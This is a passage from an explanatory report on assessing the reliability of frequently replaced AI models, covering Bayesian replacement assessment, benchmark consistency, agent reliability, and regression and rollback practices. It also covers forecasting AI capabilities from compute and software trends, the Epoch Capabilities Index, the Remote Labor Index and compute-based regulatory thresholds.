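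Retraining undermines the other assumptions too. A programmer who fixes a faulty line leaves most of the program alone, so N − k has a meaning. But retraining can adjust weights throughout a model, and the new version may fail on tasks that the old one handled. Santhanam, Farchi and Pankratius (2019) add in *Engineering Reliable Deep Learning Systems* that a trained network has no specification linking inputs to correct outputs, so there is no simple definition of a bug to count. Both growth models also assume steady use. Even if the AI model stays the same, its failure rate can jump when users start asking for different things, or fall when they learn to avoid what it does badly.

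Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, keep the idea of reliability growth but count retraining as a repair. They recommend recording the model version so that engineers can compare failure rates before and after retraining. In their worked example, four self-driving car companies reported 479 occasions between December 2017 and November 2019 when a test car left autonomous mode on California roads. The rate per mile fell at Cruise and Pony AI and stayed flat at Zoox. Waymo's estimated decline of about 2 percent a month was not distinguishable from chance once the analysis allowed for uneven monthly counts.

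This approach can show whether a series of versions is improving. It provides much less evidence about the newest version, which may have driven few miles and may depart from the trend.

### Replacing a system with one thought to be better

Some of the old evidence seems worth keeping after a replacement, but counting all of it is too generous. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, work out how much an assessor can keep. In their setup, system A has a long record and is replaced by system B, which will do the same job in the same environment. The assessor has confidence c that B is no more likely to fail than A. Regulators already reason this way informally. French railway law, for example, requires a changed system to be at least as safe overall as the one before.

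In this Bayesian method, the assessor starts with a *prior*, a distribution of belief over possible failure probabilities, and updates it with test results. Few people can justify a complete prior for two systems at once, so the assessor states only a few beliefs. The method then finds the prior that gives the worst prediction for B while still fitting those beliefs.

If the assessor knows that A fails with probability p, the worst expected failure probability for B before any tests is

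1 − c × (1 − p).

With p at 1 in 1,000 and c at 90 percent, that is about 1 in 10, because the remaining 10 percent allows for the possibility that B fails every time. A few tests make this very unlikely. The next table assumes that the assessor is 99 percent sure that A fails no more than once in 1,000 tasks, and 90 percent sure that B is no worse.

| Clean tests of B | Worst-case expected failure probability of B |
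|---|---|
| 0 | about 1 in 9 |
| 10 | about 1 in 195 |
| 1,000 | about 1 in 960 |
| 10,000 | about 1 in 1,000 |

The old claim carries over almost completely after 1,000 tests. But more tests can't support a claim better than 1 in 1,000, because the assessor never claimed that A was better than that.

The old model's record is most useful to the company with the eight-week cycle just after a replacement. Suppose that after 8,000 tasks without a failure, its assessor is 95 percent sure that the old model fails less than once in 2,700 tasks, and 90 percent sure that the new model is no worse. After the new model's first failure-free week, the formula gives a worst-case expected failure probability of about 1 in 2,300. With only 50 percent confidence that the new model is no worse, it gives about 1 in 1,400. An assessor who ignored the old model and started by treating every failure probability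 as equally likely would expect about 1 in 1,000. After eight failure-free weeks, the new model's own record would give about 1 in 8,000 on that same assumption, while the claim carried over from the old model would still be no better than 1 in 2,700.

Stronger beliefs about the old system remove that floor. If the assessor also gives A a 50 percent chance of having no faults, 10,000 tests without a failure bring the worst case for B down to about 1 in 27,000. An engineer might defend that belief about a nuclear plant's emergency shutdown system, but it would be hard to defend about a language model.

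An assessor may instead have enough data to give a full distribution for A's failure probability. In one example, the mean of that distribution is about 1 in 1,000. If the assessor is 90 percent confident that B is no worse than A, 100,000 tests without a failure support an expected failure probability of 1 in 8,800 for B. Ordinary testing, which uses no evidence from A, would need only about 40,000 tests to support the same figure at 99 percent confidence. If the assessor is certain that B is no worse, 100,000 tests support 1 in 38,000, for which ordinary testing would need 175,000. The comparison is loose, because the first method bounds an average and ordinary testing gives a confidence limit. But a long record of the old system clearly doesn't remove the need to test the new one.

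Littlewood and colleagues also warn that using the old system's distribution as the prior for the new one is optimistic, though it looks cautious. This holds even if the new system is certain to be no worse. The developers may have fixed only the old system's most frequent failures. The new system would then pass many tests and still be no better on the rare failures, so a clean run is weaker evidence than this prior implies. In the last example, after 100,000 clean tests, this prior would give about 1 in 112,000 instead of 1 in 38,000.

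The conclusion depends on where the confidence c comes from. Littlewood and colleagues suggest 50 percent as a cautious figure for bug fixes, since programmers more often improve a program than make it worse. But a part can be better by its own specification and still harm the whole system, as when Anthropic corrected a precision mismatch, removed an old workaround and exposed another bug. Unchanged software can also fail in new surroundings. A guidance component reused from the Ariane 4 rocket failed in Ariane 5, which engineers had wrongly believed would place no greater demands on it.

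### Measurements across models

Companies usually consider a new model better if its average score is higher, but it may be worse at something a user depends on. *HumanSightBench* (2026), a test of visual perception, found that no model led on every ability. For instance, GPT-6 Astra trailed Alibaba's Qwen-3.8-Max at recognizing colors. A company that sorts photographs by color could lose accuracy by switching to a model that does better overall.

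#### Getting easy questions right every time

Average scores also hide inconsistency. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants. The top five models answered 96 to 98 percent correctly on a single try, and they got at least one of four tries right for every family. When Kelly and colleagues required consistent success across repeated tries and variants, the average fell to 85.8 percent. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did best, with 92.4 percent, according to Faisal (2026) in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*.

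Much of this drop is arithmetic, since four independent answers that are each 97 percent likely to be right have only an 89 percent chance of all being right. The gap between succeeding at least once and succeeding every time still matters to anyone who automates a task, and it ranged from 7.6 percentage points for the best model to 80.1 for the worst. On easy questions, then, the strongest models are also far more consistent.

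These scores don't measure failure rates in ordinary use, because each family began with a question that at least one of five earlier models had got wrong, and visual perception accounted for 73 percent of the wrong answers. The exam also compares models at a single point in time, so it doesn't show how quickly consistency is improving.

#### Reliability and accuracy of agents

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) examined change over time by testing 15 models released over 24 months, from early 2024 to mid-2026, as agents that use tools to complete tasks. One benchmark, GAIA, has 165 research and file-handling tasks. The other, τ-bench, simulates airline customer service, and the researchers kept only 26 of its 50 tasks because the rest contained errors. They ran every task five times, and also tried it with rephrased instructions, faulty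 tools and altered data formats.

Overall reliability rose much less than accuracy. It improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. The details were more mixed:

- Newer models judged more accurately how likely they were to have succeeded, and broke the airline's rules less often.
- Most models coped well with faulty tools, but many still did worse when the researchers reworded an instruction.
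- Whether an agent succeeded on the same task every time improved little, and smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, or more so.

Part of the gap between reliability and accuracy comes from how consistency is defined. If an agent succeeds on a share s of its attempts at a task, its consistency score is (2s − 1)². Agents that always fail and agents that always succeed both score 1, while an agent that succeeds four times out of five scores 0.36. A model could therefore lose consistency as it goes from useless to mostly right. Rabanser and colleagues deliberately separate reliability from accuracy, because an agent that fails on known tasks is easier to plan around than one that fails at random. But users may see fewer failures than before even if the score grows slowly.

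The study also covers only two benchmarks and uses only one program to run the agents on each. The researchers acknowledge that their choice of metrics is subjective, and the newest models they tested are now a generation old.

#### Prompts that stop working

Teams often adjust the wording and layout of a prompt until it works with their current model. Zhao cites an experiment in which changing a prompt's format without changing its meaning shifted the accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B, an older open model, by as much as 76 percentage points. A format chosen for one model may work poorly with its successor, so updating the model can break an unchanged prompt.

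There is less direct evidence from updates. A 2023 study, also cited by Zhao, found that versions of ChatGPT tested only months apart behaved substantially differently. Such differences can break a product even if the new answers are just as good, for instance when a program requires a fixed layout. The kind of error can change too. In a 2024 comparison of several model families, models trained to follow instructions were correct more often and less sensitive to wording, but declined fewer questions and gave more plausible wrong answers. People checking the answers missed some of these errors, so a review step that worked for an older model might work less well for a newer one.

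### What engineers do about it, and what it costs

The simplest response is to *pin* a version, which means to keep using one dated release after a newer one comes out. At 1,000 checked tasks a week, the company could then lower its upper limit on the failure rate to 1 in 10,000 after 30 weeks without a failure. In that time it would miss three new models and any fixes they contained. Pinning also applies only to the model. The provider may still change the chips or serving code underneath, and all three of Anthropic's bugs in 2025 came from changes of that sort.

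*Regression tests* rerun a stored set of tasks on each new version to see whether anything that worked has stopped working. If the company can check answers automatically, it can replay 30,000 past tasks before release instead of waiting 30 weeks. This requires computing and upkeep of the tests, and the automatic checker may make errors. Zhao distinguishes tests meant to find faults from tests meant to estimate how often users will encounter them. A collection of past failures is good for finding faults, but passing it doesn't give a failure rate. To estimate that rate, the tasks have to match current use, or the engineers have to weight the results to correct for the difference.

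A *staged release* gives the new version to a small share of users first, so a serious failure affects few people. But smaller declines are hard to detect. Suppose the old model is known to fail once in 1,000 tasks and the new one fails twice as often. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference, with a 5 percent risk of a false alarm, the company would have to check about 9,000 tasks. At 1,000 tasks a week, that would take nine weeks, and the next model would already have arrived by then.

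*Rollback* means returning to the previous version when something goes wrong. It requires the company to keep the old model, its serving code and its prompts working, and users lose whatever the new version did better. Rollback works less well for agents, because restoring the old model does not undo an email or payment that the new one has already sent. Pan and colleagues therefore recommend checking an agent's actions before they take effect, and making them reversible where possible.

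Engineers can also run the old and new versions side by side on the same requests while users see only the old version's answers. This roughly doubles the computing for those requests but can save people a lot of checking. If the two versions agree on 95 percent of tasks, people need to check only the other 5 percent to see which version is better, so 1,000 checks would cover 20,000 tasks. The comparison misses errors that both versions make, which may be common if they had similar training. Testing agents this way requires a simulated environment, because otherwise both versions might issue the same refund.

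All of these methods take less work than fully retesting every release, but none replaces it entirely. Zhao suggests light monitoring between fuller test campaigns, with a written list of the changes that would require a new campaign. That list is hard to write when models, prompts, retrieved documents and serving code change on different schedules.

### Whether sooner fixes make up for thinner evidence

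Fast replacement also delivers fixes sooner. Suppose a model fails once in 1,000 tasks, and each replacement has a 90 percent chance of cutting the failure rate by a fifth and a 10 percent chance of doubling it. On average, a replacement multiplies the failure rate by 0.92, so after six replacements the expected rate is about 40 percent lower. The company could never show that any version's failure rate was below 1 in 2,700, but its users would probably be better off than if it had kept the original model for a year to build up a record.

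Whether that trade is acceptable depends on how much harm one bad version can do. In this example, there is a 47 percent chance that at least one of six replacements is bad. A programmer who reviews an assistant's suggestions can catch many of the extra errors, and the company can roll back. An agent that issues refunds unattended has no such protection, so Rabanser and colleagues want stricter reliability requirements for systems that act with less supervision.

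The argument for fast replacement is strongest for common failures, which users report within days and developers can fix in the next version. It is much weaker for rare, severe failures. A failure that occurs once in 100,000 tasks has only about an 8 percent chance of appearing in the 8,000 tasks that the company checks before moving to the next version, so the company would replace most versions before anyone learned whether they had the problem.

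## Forecasts of AI capabilities and how they have fared

Companies and governments that want to prepare for a model before it is trained need a forecast, because they can't test it yet. Most forecasts extend the trends in compute and software, then convert the combined growth into an expected level of ability.

### From growth rates to test scores

A forecaster first projects effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by software efficiency. The forecaster then uses a curve fitted to earlier models to predict a loss or test score from that projection.

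For loss, forecasters call this curve a *scaling law*. A common form is

L = E + a × F^(−α),

where F is effective compute and E is again the unavoidable error. With the exponent of 0.093 that Gundlach and colleagues found for a modern transformer, a 15-fold increase in effective compute removes about 22 percent of the avoidable error. The prediction also survives large mistakes. If effective compute turned out to be half of what the forecaster expected, the avoidable error would be only about 7 percent higher.

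Test scores are less forgiving because they usually follow an S-shaped curve. In *A Rosetta Stone*, Ho and colleagues model the expected score as

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(C − D))),

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and s is the steepness of the curve. Raising s(C − D) from −4 to 4 in equal steps of 2 gives scores of about 2, 12, 50, 88 and 98 percent. A forecaster who has seen only scores near zero can't tell how far away the steep part is. Ho and colleagues suspect that they overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks for this reason, which would make forecasts for those benchmarks too pessimistic.

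Developers also improve task performance in ways that pre-training loss does not capture. OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5 because it concentrated on later training stages with a smaller model, according to an analysis listed in Epoch AI's *AI software progress*. GPT-5 still scored 150 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, compared with 138 for GPT-4.5, so a forecast from training compute alone would have ranked them in the wrong order. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, from Forethought, a research organization that studies the transition to advanced AI, says that no one has a clean function linking compute to software gains for task performance like the one researchers have for pre-training loss.

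Task performance is easier to predict when the training recipe stays the same. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. They measured each model's *time horizon*, a metric introduced by METR. It is the length of task, in hours of expert human work, that a model completes half the time. On a logarithmic scale, a single slope relating compute to time horizon in both families explained 91 percent of the variation within them. But the gains leveled off somewhat for the largest models, and a forecaster looking several years ahead can't assume that recipes will stay the same.

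### When compute growth slows

Multiplying the two growth rates works for a forecast only if they are *separable*, meaning software would improve at the same pace whatever happened to compute. Suppose training compute has grown 5× per year and software efficiency 3×, so effective compute has grown 15× per year. Now suppose compute growth falls to 2.5× per year.

If software progress is independent of compute, software still improves 3× per year, and with compute growing 2.5× per year, effective compute grows 7.5×. But software gains might instead be a power of compute. In the past, software improved 3× per year while compute grew 5×, which gives an exponent of ln 3 / ln 5, or about 0.68. Software would then improve by only 2.5^0.68, or about 1.9× per year.

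| How software depends on compute | Software gain per year | Effective compute per year | Effective compute after three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 3× | 7.5× | about 420× |
| Half of the gain does | 2.4× | 5.9× | about 210× |
| Entirely, as a power | 1.9× | 4.7× | about 100× |

In the last case, effective compute would take about 3.9 years to grow 420-fold, a delay of 11 months. A complete halt in compute growth would widen the gap between the cases, since software would keep improving 3× per year if its progress were independent of compute growth and would stop improving if it were fully dependent on it.

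Every row fits the past equally well, because compute grew at a steady 5× throughout. Software progress probably depends on compute to some extent, because the largest measured gains depended on scale and researchers need computing power for their experiments. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) suggests that software progress might be half as fast if training compute stayed constant, which is the assumption behind the middle row.

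### Published forecasts of a slowdown

Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* gives a reason to expect slower growth in computing. A company can rent a small cluster almost immediately, but buying tens of thousands of chips takes about half a year, building a very large data center takes two to three years, and building a new chip factory takes four to five. Epoch AI estimates that each tenfold increase in a company's computing adds about a year to the time between planning a model and releasing it. Investors want to see returns before they pay for the next expansion, so longer waits slow growth. If past trends continued, OpenAI would have a trillion dollars' worth of computing around 2030, but longer lead times would delay this to around 2035.

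The predicted slowdown applies to a company's total computing, and Epoch AI expected that leading companies could keep increasing training compute 5× per year for another year or two by giving training a larger share of that total. Companies may also build faster than usual, as xAI did when it finished its first Colossus data center in 122 days. The slowdown has not clearly appeared so far. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report some signs that growth in new computing capacity has slowed further since 2024, but the change is not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations.

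Whitfill and colleagues worked out what such a slowdown would do to capabilities. Their model of research is

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × R^λ,

where A is software efficiency and R is the computing that researchers use for experiments. The exponent β describes how much harder new ideas become to find, and λ describes how much extra experiments help. Dividing both sides by A shows that software can improve at a steady rate only if A^β grows as fast as R^λ. Software is then a power of research compute, with exponent λ/β, as in the last row of the table.

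From this and the steady past growth of time horizons and compute, they conclude that the two growth rates are proportional. Time horizons have historically doubled about every seven months. If compute growth fell from 5× to 2.5× per year, the doubling time would lengthen to about 12 months, since the logarithm of 2.5 is 57 percent of the logarithm of 5.

OpenAI's own spending projections imply that its compute will grow at roughly the old rate until about 2028 and more slowly afterward. In a forecast based on these projections, the slowdown delays the date when AI systems complete month-long software tasks half the time from 2029 to 2033. For an 80 percent success rate, the delay is seven years, because models reach that level later and more of the remaining progress falls in the slow period. A compute slowdown would therefore delay dependable systems by more than the usual 50 percent figure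 suggests.

Another forecast, *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons*, assumes that data center growth slows around 2029, partly because a five-gigawatt site would cost about $200 billion. It predicts that models will pass a one-month time horizon by 2030–2032 at a 50 percent success rate, but not at 80 percent.

Whitfill and colleagues' forecast of long delays assumes that research is limited by computing rather than by the number or skill of researchers. If AI systems could do research well enough to make up for fewer experiments, the delays would be shorter. The forecast also assumes that past growth was steady, which is doubtful. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* found that growth in time horizons sped up by 40 percent in October 2024 while training compute stayed on its 5× trend, so the ratio between the two growth rates can change. The forecast remains untested because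 the slowdown it predicts begins in about 2028.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) applies the S-curve method to scores from many benchmarks. Epoch AI sets the index's scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) scores 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) scores 150.

Epoch AI measures progress by fitting straight lines to the scores of models that ranked highest when they came out. The line for non-reasoning models runs from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and rises by about 6 points per year. The line for reasoning models starts with OpenAI's o1-mini in September 2024 and rises by 14 points per year. An earlier Epoch AI analysis, with data going back to December 2021, found that progress sped up in April 2024, from about 8 to about 15 points per year. Both analyses show an acceleration, but its date and size depend on which models the analysts include.

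Extending both lines shows how each would have performed as a forecast:

| Model and release date | Non-reasoning trend, extended | Reasoning trend | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, August 2025 | 138 | 150 | 150 |
| Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | 144 | 162 | 162 |
| Claude Fable 5.2, November 2026 | 146 | 168 | 174 |

Extending the older trend to June 2026 would have given a forecast 19 points too low, a gap equal to about three years of progress at the older rate. The reasoning trend matches GPT-5 and Fable 5 partly because Epoch AI used their scores to draw it. Fable 5.2 is a better test of the trend because Epoch AI drew the line from data as of September 1, more than two months before the model's release.

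Fable 5.2 scored about 6 points above the trend line, or about five months of progress at the current rate. Epoch AI's 90 percent prediction interval for that date ran from about 164 to 174, so the score was at its upper edge. Bogaart and colleagues point out that the score is a single data point. Epoch AI had also just changed its statistical method, which moved the scores of stronger models by about one point on average. Some scores moved more between publications. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Lee, September) listed GPT-6 Astra at 166, and Bogaart and colleagues listed it at 169 in November. If the scale has drifted upward since September, part of Fable 5.2's lead over the trend came from changes in scoring.

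### The Remote Labor Index

The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation, audio and data analysis, and measures how often their work is at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent succeeded on 2.5 percent of projects when the benchmark appeared in October 2025. By July 2026, according to the newsletter Import AI (2026), the success rate had reached 6.3 percent for GPT-5.5, 8.3 percent for Claude Opus 4.8 and 16.1 percent for Claude Fable 5. Anthropic reported 41.3 percent for Fable 5.2 in November.

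In percentage points, progress seems to have accelerated sharply. The top score rose by about 1.7 points per month from the benchmark's launch to Fable 5's release in June, and by 5 points per month from then until Fable 5.2. But an S-shaped curve rises slowly near zero and fastest near 50 percent, even when capability grows steadily. Converting the scores to log-odds, the logarithm of successes divided by failures, removes that effect:

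| Best model | Score | Log-odds | Change per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| At launch, October 2025 | 2.5% | −3.66 | |
| Fable 5, June 2026 | 16.1% | −1.65 | 0.25 |
| Fable 5.2, November 2026 | 41.3% | −0.35 | 0.26 |

On the log-odds scale, progress was almost steady. In the summer of 2026, extending the percentages in a straight line would have given a forecast of about 25 percent for November, while extending the log-odds would have given about 40 percent. The log-odds forecast is close to the actual score partly by luck, because it rests on only two earlier scores. No one could have made it in October 2025, when there was only one score, near the bottom of the curve.

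### Forecasts by people

Experts can adjust a forecast for news that a trend line leaves out. Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* describes one such forecast, by a METR researcher. On January 14, 2026, the longest measured time horizon was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5. Extending the historical trend put it at a little under 20 hours by the end of the year. The researcher allowed for some acceleration and gave a median forecast of 24 hours, with a 20 percent chance of more than 40.

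In February, METR estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released only two and a half months after its predecessor. The researcher decided that the forecast had been much too low and raised it to over 100 hours. Because the test contained few tasks as long as 12 hours, METR's estimate was weak evidence, with a 95 percent interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The researcher relied more on which tasks agents had completed. Opus 4.6 had solved, at least once, 14 of the 19 tasks that would take a person more than eight hours, and agents elsewhere had completed some very precisely specified projects that would take a person weeks or months.

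The researcher made this revision ten months before the deadline, so it shows a change of mind rather than the forecast's outcome. The outcome may never be known, because the researcher doubted that METR could build tasks long enough to test the forecast. People may also be more likely to write about failed forecasts than about roughly accurate ones.

Other forecasts have been too high. The developers in METR's first trial expected AI to save them time, but it slowed them down. They were predicting how useful a tool would be in their own work, which also depended on how long they spent checking and correcting its output. The forecasts that were too low were about what models could do on defined tasks. An expert can therefore underestimate next year's test scores and still overestimate how much time the same models will save.

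### Whether hardware, software or process caused the surprises

Hardware is an unlikely explanation for the acceleration in 2024. Training compute grew at about 5× per year both before and after it, and the price-performance of chips had hardly improved in the preceding year and a half. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) points to three changes that came within a few months of each other: developers used more reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scored attempts; models began writing out their reasoning before answering; and companies used more computing for each answer. The first two are software changes, and the third also uses hardware but isn't counted in training compute. A forecaster who tracked only training compute and pre-training efficiency would have missed all three.

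The choice of benchmark also affects how large the acceleration looks. Epoch AI fitted several kinds of curve to early data and checked which best predicted later scores. A fit with a break between non-reasoning and reasoning models did best for the ECI, METR's time horizons and an index of mathematics tests. A single straight line did best for WeirdML, a set of unusual programming problems that allows five attempts and no outside tools. WeirdML had only about a year of scores from before reasoning models, so a break could have gone unnoticed.

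The three measures that sped up lean heavily on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check answers. This also makes reinforcement learning easier, so models may have improved fastest at the skills these benchmarks measure. An overall score can also mislead by hiding differences between these fields. When Lee put GPT-6 Astra's overall score at 166, it scored 170 on mathematics but 164 on software engineering, below the older Claude Fable 5.1's 167.

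Tests on ordinary work give lower results. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models tasks that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, such as graphic design and research planning, and graded their work by the standards the institute applies to people. The leading models scored 65 percent on average. In a November follow-up, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found that none of six models, including the two at the top of the ECI, met the standard for an employee. An employer could not have learned from an accurate forecast of the ECI when models would meet that standard.

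A faster development process may have contributed to Fable 5.2's score. Bogaart and colleagues mention that AI's growing role in AI research could speed up progress. The timing fits *TasteVal*, in which models' skill at choosing experiments has grown faster since December 2025. But no one has published an estimate of how much of the improvement came from AI-assisted research, and a larger training run or better data could have produced the same score.

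### Rules that depend on compute

Some laws use training compute to forecast risk, because regulators can estimate compute before anyone has tested the model. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. A 2023 US executive order required companies to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations, until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, also use compute as a stand-in for risk when they discuss how countries could check one another's training runs. They list algorithmic progress among the main difficulties.

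Software progress makes a fixed threshold drift, because each year a developer can reach the same capability with less compute. How fast it drifts depends on the rate of software progress:

| Software gain per year | Time until a given capability needs a tenth of the compute |
|---|---|
| 1.5× | 5.7 years |
| 1.9× | 3.6 years |
| 3× | 2.1 years |
| 10× | 1 year |

NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra illustrates the effect. Its pre-training took about 6.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is below the EU's threshold, although later training stages add to the total. The model scores 143 on the ECI, compared with 126 for GPT-4 in 2023 and 138 for GPT-4.5 in 2025.

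A regulator could lower the threshold every year to keep up, but would then have more companies to watch. A thousand H100 chips running at 40 percent of peak speed need about 290 days for 10²⁵ FLOP but only 29 for 10²⁴. Leaving the threshold unchanged also brings in more models over time. If the largest runs grow 5× per year, the largest run in three years will be 125 times the size of today's largest, and many more companies will be able to afford a run of today's largest size.

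#### How scale dependence changes the drift

If software gains depend on scale, a cap on training runs could stay effective for longer. Forethought discusses a proposed international agreement that would limit runs to 10²⁴ FLOP and assumes that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year. That rate comes from a period in which training runs were growing. Using the experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, Forethought estimates that efficiency doubled about every 7 months as compute rose along its historical path, but only about every 13 months at a constant 10¹⁸ FLOP. At the slower rate, about 1.9× per year, the compute needed for a given capability would take 3.6 years to fall tenfold, compared with about 2 years at the faster rate.

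Even the 13-month figure comes almost entirely from the switch to transformers, which has already happened, so further progress under a cap could be slower still. But the experiments measured pre-training loss, and reinforcement learning, which they did not test, has since raised task performance. Forethought thinks that reinforcement learning probably also works better at larger scales, but found no conclusive evidence. Some improvements may even favor small runs. Forethought cites a paper which found that filtering training data helps at low compute but hurts at high compute.

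The same reasoning counts against plans that would let training runs grow while holding back research on algorithms. An improvement that is barely noticeable in a small experiment can be obvious in a large one. Even a badly built transformer would beat the older LSTM design by a wide margin at today's scale, so it would be hard to stop researchers from finding such methods.

#### When companies test again

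AI companies have used similar triggers to decide when a model needs new safety tests. Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy (2023) called for an evaluation after every fourfold increase in effective compute and at least every three months. Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework (2024) set a goal of evaluating models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of further training progress.

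Effective compute suits this purpose better than raw FLOP, because a rule based on FLOP alone would have treated GPT-5 as a smaller step than GPT-4.5. But a company can calculate effective compute only if it knows how fast its software is improving. With compute growing 5× per year and software 3×, effective compute increases fourfold in about six months. Under Ho's 80 percent range for software progress, 2× to 50× per year, the same increase could take three to seven months. The time limit makes this uncertainty less dangerous, because it requires a test even if the company has underestimated its software progress. It also covers improvements that are hard to express as compute, such as giving a model better tools.

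### Whether the total is smoother than its parts

Some forecasters regard these uncertainties as secondary because overall progress has been steady even as its causes changed. The ECI supports this view. Thirteen reasoning models set records between September 2024 and June 2026, and all were within about 2.2 points of the trend line, or eight weeks of progress. During those 21 months, buyers switched to a new generation of chips and developers moved much of their effort from pre-training to reinforcement learning.

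Progress may have been this steady partly because developers switch to another source of improvement when one runs low. Forethought suggests that progress in 2025 was slower than it would have been with more good internet text, but that new techniques such as reinforcement learning kept up the overall pace. Competition also helps, because when one company has a slow quarter, another usually releases something better. GPT-4 held the top ECI score for about a year, but Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in July that no later model had led for much more than three months.

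The index averages many benchmarks, which also smooths the line because a jump in one field has a limited effect. The trend uses only record-setting models, which smooths the line further by leaving out disappointing releases. People who use one particular model or need one skill will see more uneven progress than the line suggests.

Non-reasoning models followed a fairly straight line for two years before reasoning models changed the trend. Forecasters who extrapolated that line would have missed more than half of the progress that followed. Changes in different parts of AI development can offset one another when they happen at different times, but a large enough change in one part can still shift the overall trend.

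All thirteen models came from a period of rapid growth in training compute, so the record since 2024 supports forecasts a few months ahead better than it supports forecasts of a compute slowdown.
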